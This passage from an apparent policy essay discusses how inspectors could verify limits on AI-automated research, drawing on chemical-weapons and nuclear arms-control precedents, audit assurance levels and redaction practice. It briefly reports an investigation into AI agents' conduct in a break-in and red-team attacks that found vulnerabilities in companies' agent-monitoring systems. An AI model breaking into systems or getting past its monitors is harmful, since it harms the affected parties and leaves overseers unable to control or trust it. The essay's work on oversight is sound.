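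Syria still had bombs from its chemical weapons stockpile years later. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (September 2026) reported that the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014. A new government was in power by then.

Several features of the convention probably discourage requests for challenge inspections. The OPCW can't begin one itself, so one government has to accuse another by name. The OPCW's executive council can then vote by a three-quarters majority to block a request it considers frivolous or abusive. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks reckless and the accused can claim vindication, even if the weapons are somewhere else. The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned about the site. Harack and colleagues describe this as a general problem with intelligence, since disclosing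 a finding can expose its source. A government takes much less risk by asking privately for an explanation.

The unused right may still have deterred some violations, but nobody can tell how many. An AI agreement could make such visits less insulting by letting the inspectorate start them itself and choose some locations at random. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches.

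Speed would matter more than it does in chemical weapons inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a country up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive to let them into the disputed site. Chemical residues may last that long, but digital records are easier to lose, so an AI agreement should require the site to preserve its records as soon as it is notified of an inspection.

### When the accused denies it

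A company accused of running a secret project can't prove that no such project exists, just as Iraq couldn't prove that it had no weapons of mass destruction. If the company had to prove this, any accuser could get it punished. But if investigators had to prove what a suspected project was doing before they could enter the building, they would rarely get inside.

A burden of proof that shifts after a first finding would avoid both problems. Investigators would first have to give specific grounds for suspicion, such as a shipment of chips that matches no declared site. The standard could be low, because an unnecessary visit does limited harm. By the earlier formula, a 1% chance that a hidden project exists is enough to justify a visit if missing the project is 100 times as bad as visiting unnecessarily.

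The company would then have to open the building to inspectors or say where the chips went. An innocent company can usually do that, and refusing could be an offence in itself. But investigators should still have to prove that a hidden project existed before the company is punished for running one.

A duty to register every cluster above a certain size would make violations much easier to prove. Investigators would need to prove only that the cluster existed and that its owner had not registered it. They wouldn't have to show how much of the cluster's research was automated, which is difficult even at a company that cooperates.

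Missing chips are weaker evidence than an unregistered cluster. Suppose a country has a million AI chips and can account for 99.9% of them. The other 1,000 could be broken, lost or miscounted, but they would also be enough for a typical innovation in 2028 if Barnett's trend holds. A gap that small would justify questions about particular shipments, but if inspectors treated it as proof of a hidden project, they would condemn countries for ordinary bookkeeping errors.

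Similarly, a judge could rely on secret intelligence to approve a search, but any penalty should rest on what the search finds, because a company can't answer evidence it isn't allowed to see.

If the search finds nothing, the inspectorate should clear the company of that allegation and state the smallest project its search could have detected. Evidence could support a statement such as "We found no sign of an undeclared cluster of more than 1,000 chips," but no search could support the claim that there are no undeclared projects at all.

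## Trade secrets, and who the inspectors are

Inspectors who search a suspected site or visit a declared one may see things the owner has good reason to keep private. The most sensitive are methods that speed up research, since a leak would help competitors speed up too.

How much trade secrecy limits what inspectors can report depends on the question they are investigating. In the summer of 2026, three investigators working for METR studied how OpenAI's agents had behaved in the Hugging Face break-in. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), they spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment and agreed beforehand on seven questions to answer. OpenAI could redact their report, but they stated that it had cut nothing important to their conclusions. Anthropic, however, redacted most of METR's best evidence about its own acceleration. A likely reason for the difference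 is that an explanation of how a company doubled its pace could help competitors do the same, while an account of a break-in doesn't help anyone build a better model.

Enforcing a limit on automation could expose a company's trade secrets, depending on what inspectors have to check. A record of who approved a training run reveals few of them, but an inspector who had to work out why progress sped up would need to know how the company trains its models.

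### Showing evidence without giving it away

Managed access lets inspectors enter a site but limits what they see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country facing a challenge inspection may cover equipment, put away sensitive papers and log off computers at the site. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern another way. An AI company could similarly hide the details of a training method but show who proposed it and which experiments supported it.

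Anthropic began a looser form of managed access in October 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic is instead giving METR "employee-like access". Six METR employees now have workspace, company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight* that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require some redactions, however. A company can usually see what people open on its machines, which helps it trace leaks but also shows it what the evaluators are looking into.

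A reading room is stricter. The company puts its most sensitive documents on a computer with no network connection, and a few inspectors read them there and leave with only their notes. METR already restricts information among its own staff in a similar way. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about a company's unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. The drawback is that fewer colleagues can catch a mistake. If only two of ten inspectors have seen the decisive document, the other eight, like the public, have to trust those two about its contents.

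Aggregate reporting hides each company's figures in a total. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess companies one by one and combine the results into public assessments of the whole industry. Combined results can inform the public, but a regulator can't use them to enforce a limit.

Findings-only tools, such as an AI code reviewer or a cryptographic proof, report a conclusion and keep the material behind it private. They leak less, but Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that even a series of summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Whoever stores the reports can also reanalyse them later with better AI. Daley wants the inspected side to be able to check what a system collected, kept and passed on. He calls this "filterability" and accepts that nobody knows whether it would work against a determined state.

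Whichever method inspectors use, they can at least tell readers what is missing. METR's practice on this has varied. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies could redact any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were left out without notice. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, but did not need their approval. Any company could have withdrawn partway through.

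METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers a report by Anthropic that relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including the staff survey. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold that evidence. A law could improve on this by requiring the company to note, wherever it cuts text, what the text was about and why it was removed, and by letting a judge or regulator settle disputes. The regulator should also get the full text.

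### The cost in public confidence

All these methods require the public to trust somebody. Suppose a citizen thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is over its limit, and an inspector whose verdicts are right 90% of the time then clears it. If she trusts the inspector, her estimate should fall to about 3%. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that this inspector would clear any company, whether or not it was over its limit, her estimate should fall only to about 9%, which is three times as high.

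Published evidence lets people test whether such suspicions are fair. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outsiders can spot incompetent or overly friendly evaluators. Outside scientists also have less to gain from moving fast than company employees do, and might strike a different balance between speed and safety. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, concedes that perfect transparency isn't possible. The report on the break-in explained the investigators' methods but left out their prompts and code.

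Governments could also abolish the secrets. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. Roughly, everyone could see anything that any AI researcher could see, such as training code, and could run any experiment that a researcher could run. Companies would then have no research secrets for inspectors to leak, but a hidden project could use everything they published. Such openness would be much safer if a limit on development were already working, so it can't be how governments get the first limit to work.

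### How much an audit can support

Readers of an audit need to know how much of it depends on taking the company's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this.

- At AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues call this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI.
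- At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, take less on trust and look at the whole company. This is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- At AAL-3, auditors take still fewer assumptions for granted.
- At AAL-4, verification is continuous, and auditors can rule out any significant deception by the company.

They consider the top two levels infeasible for now, for both technical and organisational reasons.

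The levels cover safety and security in general, but they can be applied to claims about automation. An AAL-1 audit could support the claim that one model reached a certain score on a test of AI research. Claims about a whole company, such as "AI leads 26% of our research" or "a person approved every large training run", need at least AAL-2. AAL-2 is enough only if nobody is falsifying the records on a large scale, and a company facing a penalty has a reason to falsify them. Auditors would need AAL-4 to show that no AI system leads any line of research, because a single concealed project would make that claim false.

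METR's assessment of Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2. It covered the whole company and drew on internal data and interviews, but METR accepted the scores that Anthropic supplied. A law written today could require AAL-2, with extra checks against records that the company doesn't control, such as cloud bills. If it instead required proof of compliance at AAL-4, no company could pass.

Cotra objects that it is too early to talk about auditing, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. That is a good reason not to base a law on claims of safety, but it applies much less to a count of chip-hours or a list of approvals.

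### Five kinds of inspector

The same evidence can persuade one audience and leave another unmoved, depending on who collected it.

| Inspector | Where the right to inspect comes from | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited evaluator | The company's consent | Can start now | The company can withdraw consent |
| Licensed auditor | A law that requires audits | Answers to a licensing body | May depend on fees from the company |
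| Regulator's resident staff | National law | Sees daily work and can demand records | May grow close to the company, and other countries may distrust it |
| Rival state | A treaty between the two sides | Has every reason to find a violation | Has every reason to steal secrets |
| Treaty body | A treaty among many states | Its findings are harder to dismiss as partisan | Slow to set up |

Invited evaluators have found real problems. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI later in the year, with similar results. METR is funded by donations and promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove.

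*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the companies. A lead investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials also argue that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. Their expertise explains why the ties exist, but it doesn't make a finding more believable to someone who distrusts the whole group.

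Curi also quoted Henry Papadatos, the director of SaferAI, who welcomed what companies were doing but objected that it was "only based on their goodwill". Voluntary access still lets evaluators develop their methods before a law exists. Brundage and colleagues add that early habits of access and disclosure can shape what later laws can realistically demand. These habits could also weaken later laws, since companies could cite generous redaction rights as normal practice. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR has not intended to claim that it audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

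Licensed auditors will have more work when Illinois's audit requirement begins in 2028. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, they can shop around for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts to prevent this, along with disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between a company and its auditor. They also want other ways of paying auditors. For example, a regulator could collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors itself.

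The United States has stationed resident inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978. They are government employees who work at the plant, so they can look at a problem on the day it happens. Dario Amodei cited a different precedent for embedded evaluators, the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But as Gyges objected, a regulator can compel a bank to act, while METR has only the authority Anthropic allows it.

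### What past treaties used

A regulator's staff can do little to reassure another country, so agreements between states need other inspectors. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, used a database at Uppsala University to study 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Treaties between two states used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and inspectors from an international institution 4.9% of the time. Treaties among many states used international inspectors 47.4% of the time.

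Part of the reason is that two states form only one pair, but 20 states form 190, and arranging that many mutual inspections would be very hard. Inspectors working for an institution also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other, perhaps because a permanent body can invest in cameras, seals and sensors.

The best-known case of rivals inspecting each other began under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked departing trucks for a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This approach suits AI research less well, because a new training method can leave in a small file, without passing through a gate as a missile must. When Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese laboratories review each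 other's models, some people thought it unlikely because the competition is so fierce, according to Curi.

For an AI treaty with many members, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new body that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with site visits as a backup. Unexplained chip use would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another.

Their figures cover what governments agreed to, not whether it worked. The analysis came out of a two-day workshop. More than half of the mechanisms in the larger treaties did not use an institution's inspectors. Still, pairs of states have hardly ever handed inspections to a neutral body, which is a useful warning for anyone who expects Washington and Beijing to do so.

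### Three inspections or seven

No inspector can remove all doubt, so the parties have to decide how much doubt they will accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. As Daley recounts, both numbers were political judgements rather than seismologists' estimates. They reflected how much uncertainty each government could live with, and the Soviet number also reflected how much spying Moscow would tolerate.

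An invented example shows why science could not settle the choice between three inspections and seven. Suppose instruments record 40 suspicious tremors in a year, and five are secret tests. Inspectors who pick tremors at random have a 34% chance of visiting at least one test site with three inspections and a 64% chance with seven. With only one secret test, the chances fall to 7.5% and 17.5%. Seven is clearly better, but whether 64% is good enough can't be calculated, because it depends on how dangerous a few hidden tests would be and how much an inspector might learn about other things on the way.

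The negotiators also disagreed on other points, such as inspection procedures, and did not reach a full ban. The treaty that the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

Opponents of a test ban had real technical doubts, because a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity and nobody knew how easy that would be. Opponents assumed it was easy and called any remaining risk disqualifying, while supporters stressed how hard it was and the consequences of getting caught. Daley expects the same argument over AI, about how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly, and with what probability. Fear of spying leads each side to restrict access, which leaves more doubt, and critics then use the doubt to demand more access.

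To slow this cycle, he suggests that companies, chip makers and independent scientists from both sides test the monitoring tools together before their governments commit to positions. Scientists spent two decades doing this for nuclear test monitoring. An AI version would have to work in much shorter rounds.

A limit on automation needs the same kind of decision. If legislators don't state what probability of detection they will accept, each inspection result will restart the argument about whether the rule can be verified.

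### Finding enough people

Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the chemical and nuclear agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Even the highest inspector salary is about a quarter of the lowest engineer salary in these ranges. In Haggstrom's *The situation we are in*, an evaluator says METR and similar organisations are already "woefully under-resourced" and struggle to build tests fast enough and to read all the claims that developers make.

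Money could solve part of this. A regulator that placed eight people at each of five companies and paid them $1 million each would spend $40 million a year on salaries, less than the commitments of about $71 million that METR raised in six months of 2026. But most governments couldn't pay such salaries under their normal scales. The people they hired would also mostly come from the companies under inspection. Requiring former employees to wait a long time before they inspect would protect independence but shrink an already small pool. One compromise is to bar people only from inspecting their own former employer.

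Many of the tasks also don't need a frontier researcher. An accountant can match chip invoices to job records, and an experienced investigator may be better than an engineer at questioning managers separately.

### Audits that go out of date

Chemical weapons inspectors still largely use procedures from 1997 because the weapons haven't fundamentally changed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities, by contrast, change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. An annual audit could have missed the entire 2026 rise in the share of Anthropic's work that Claude leads.

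Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each finding and withdraw the finding automatically if those conditions stopped holding. A finding might hold, for example, only until the company gives its staff a new model. Inspectors would occasionally review slow-changing things, such as management, in depth, monitor fast-changing things automatically, and do a new review after a major release or incident. Resident inspectors would make this easier, because they wouldn't have to negotiate access each time.

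### Privacy, spying and repression

Agents' transcripts are the best evidence of who directs research, but they may also include an engineer's questions about an illness or complaints about her manager. Inspectors can reduce the intrusion by starting with records of chips and agents, filtering out transcripts unrelated to AI development, and reading a named person's messages only on specific grounds. They should search personal phones only with a judge's approval. People who want to hide a decision can still discuss it on their phones, so a government that accepts this limit is again choosing how much doubt to tolerate.

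Inspectors are also a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key for using public models and run up a large bill. In May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security. An inspectorate that held the secrets of five frontier companies would attract much more capable attackers. The best protection is for inspectors to read sensitive material on the company's premises and take away only their findings.

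Governments could abuse inspections too. Officials allowed to read every transcript could search for customers who criticise them, or repeatedly send inspectors to a company that had displeased them. A law can restrict inspectors to evidence about AI development, make it a crime to use that evidence for anything else, and require a log of every file they open. Companies should also be able to challenge an inspection and its findings in court.

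These safeguards depend on courts that can overrule the government. Without such courts, a foreign or international inspector with no power to arrest anyone might be less dangerous to the people being inspected than their own state's regulator. But the state might still punish them for what they told the inspector.
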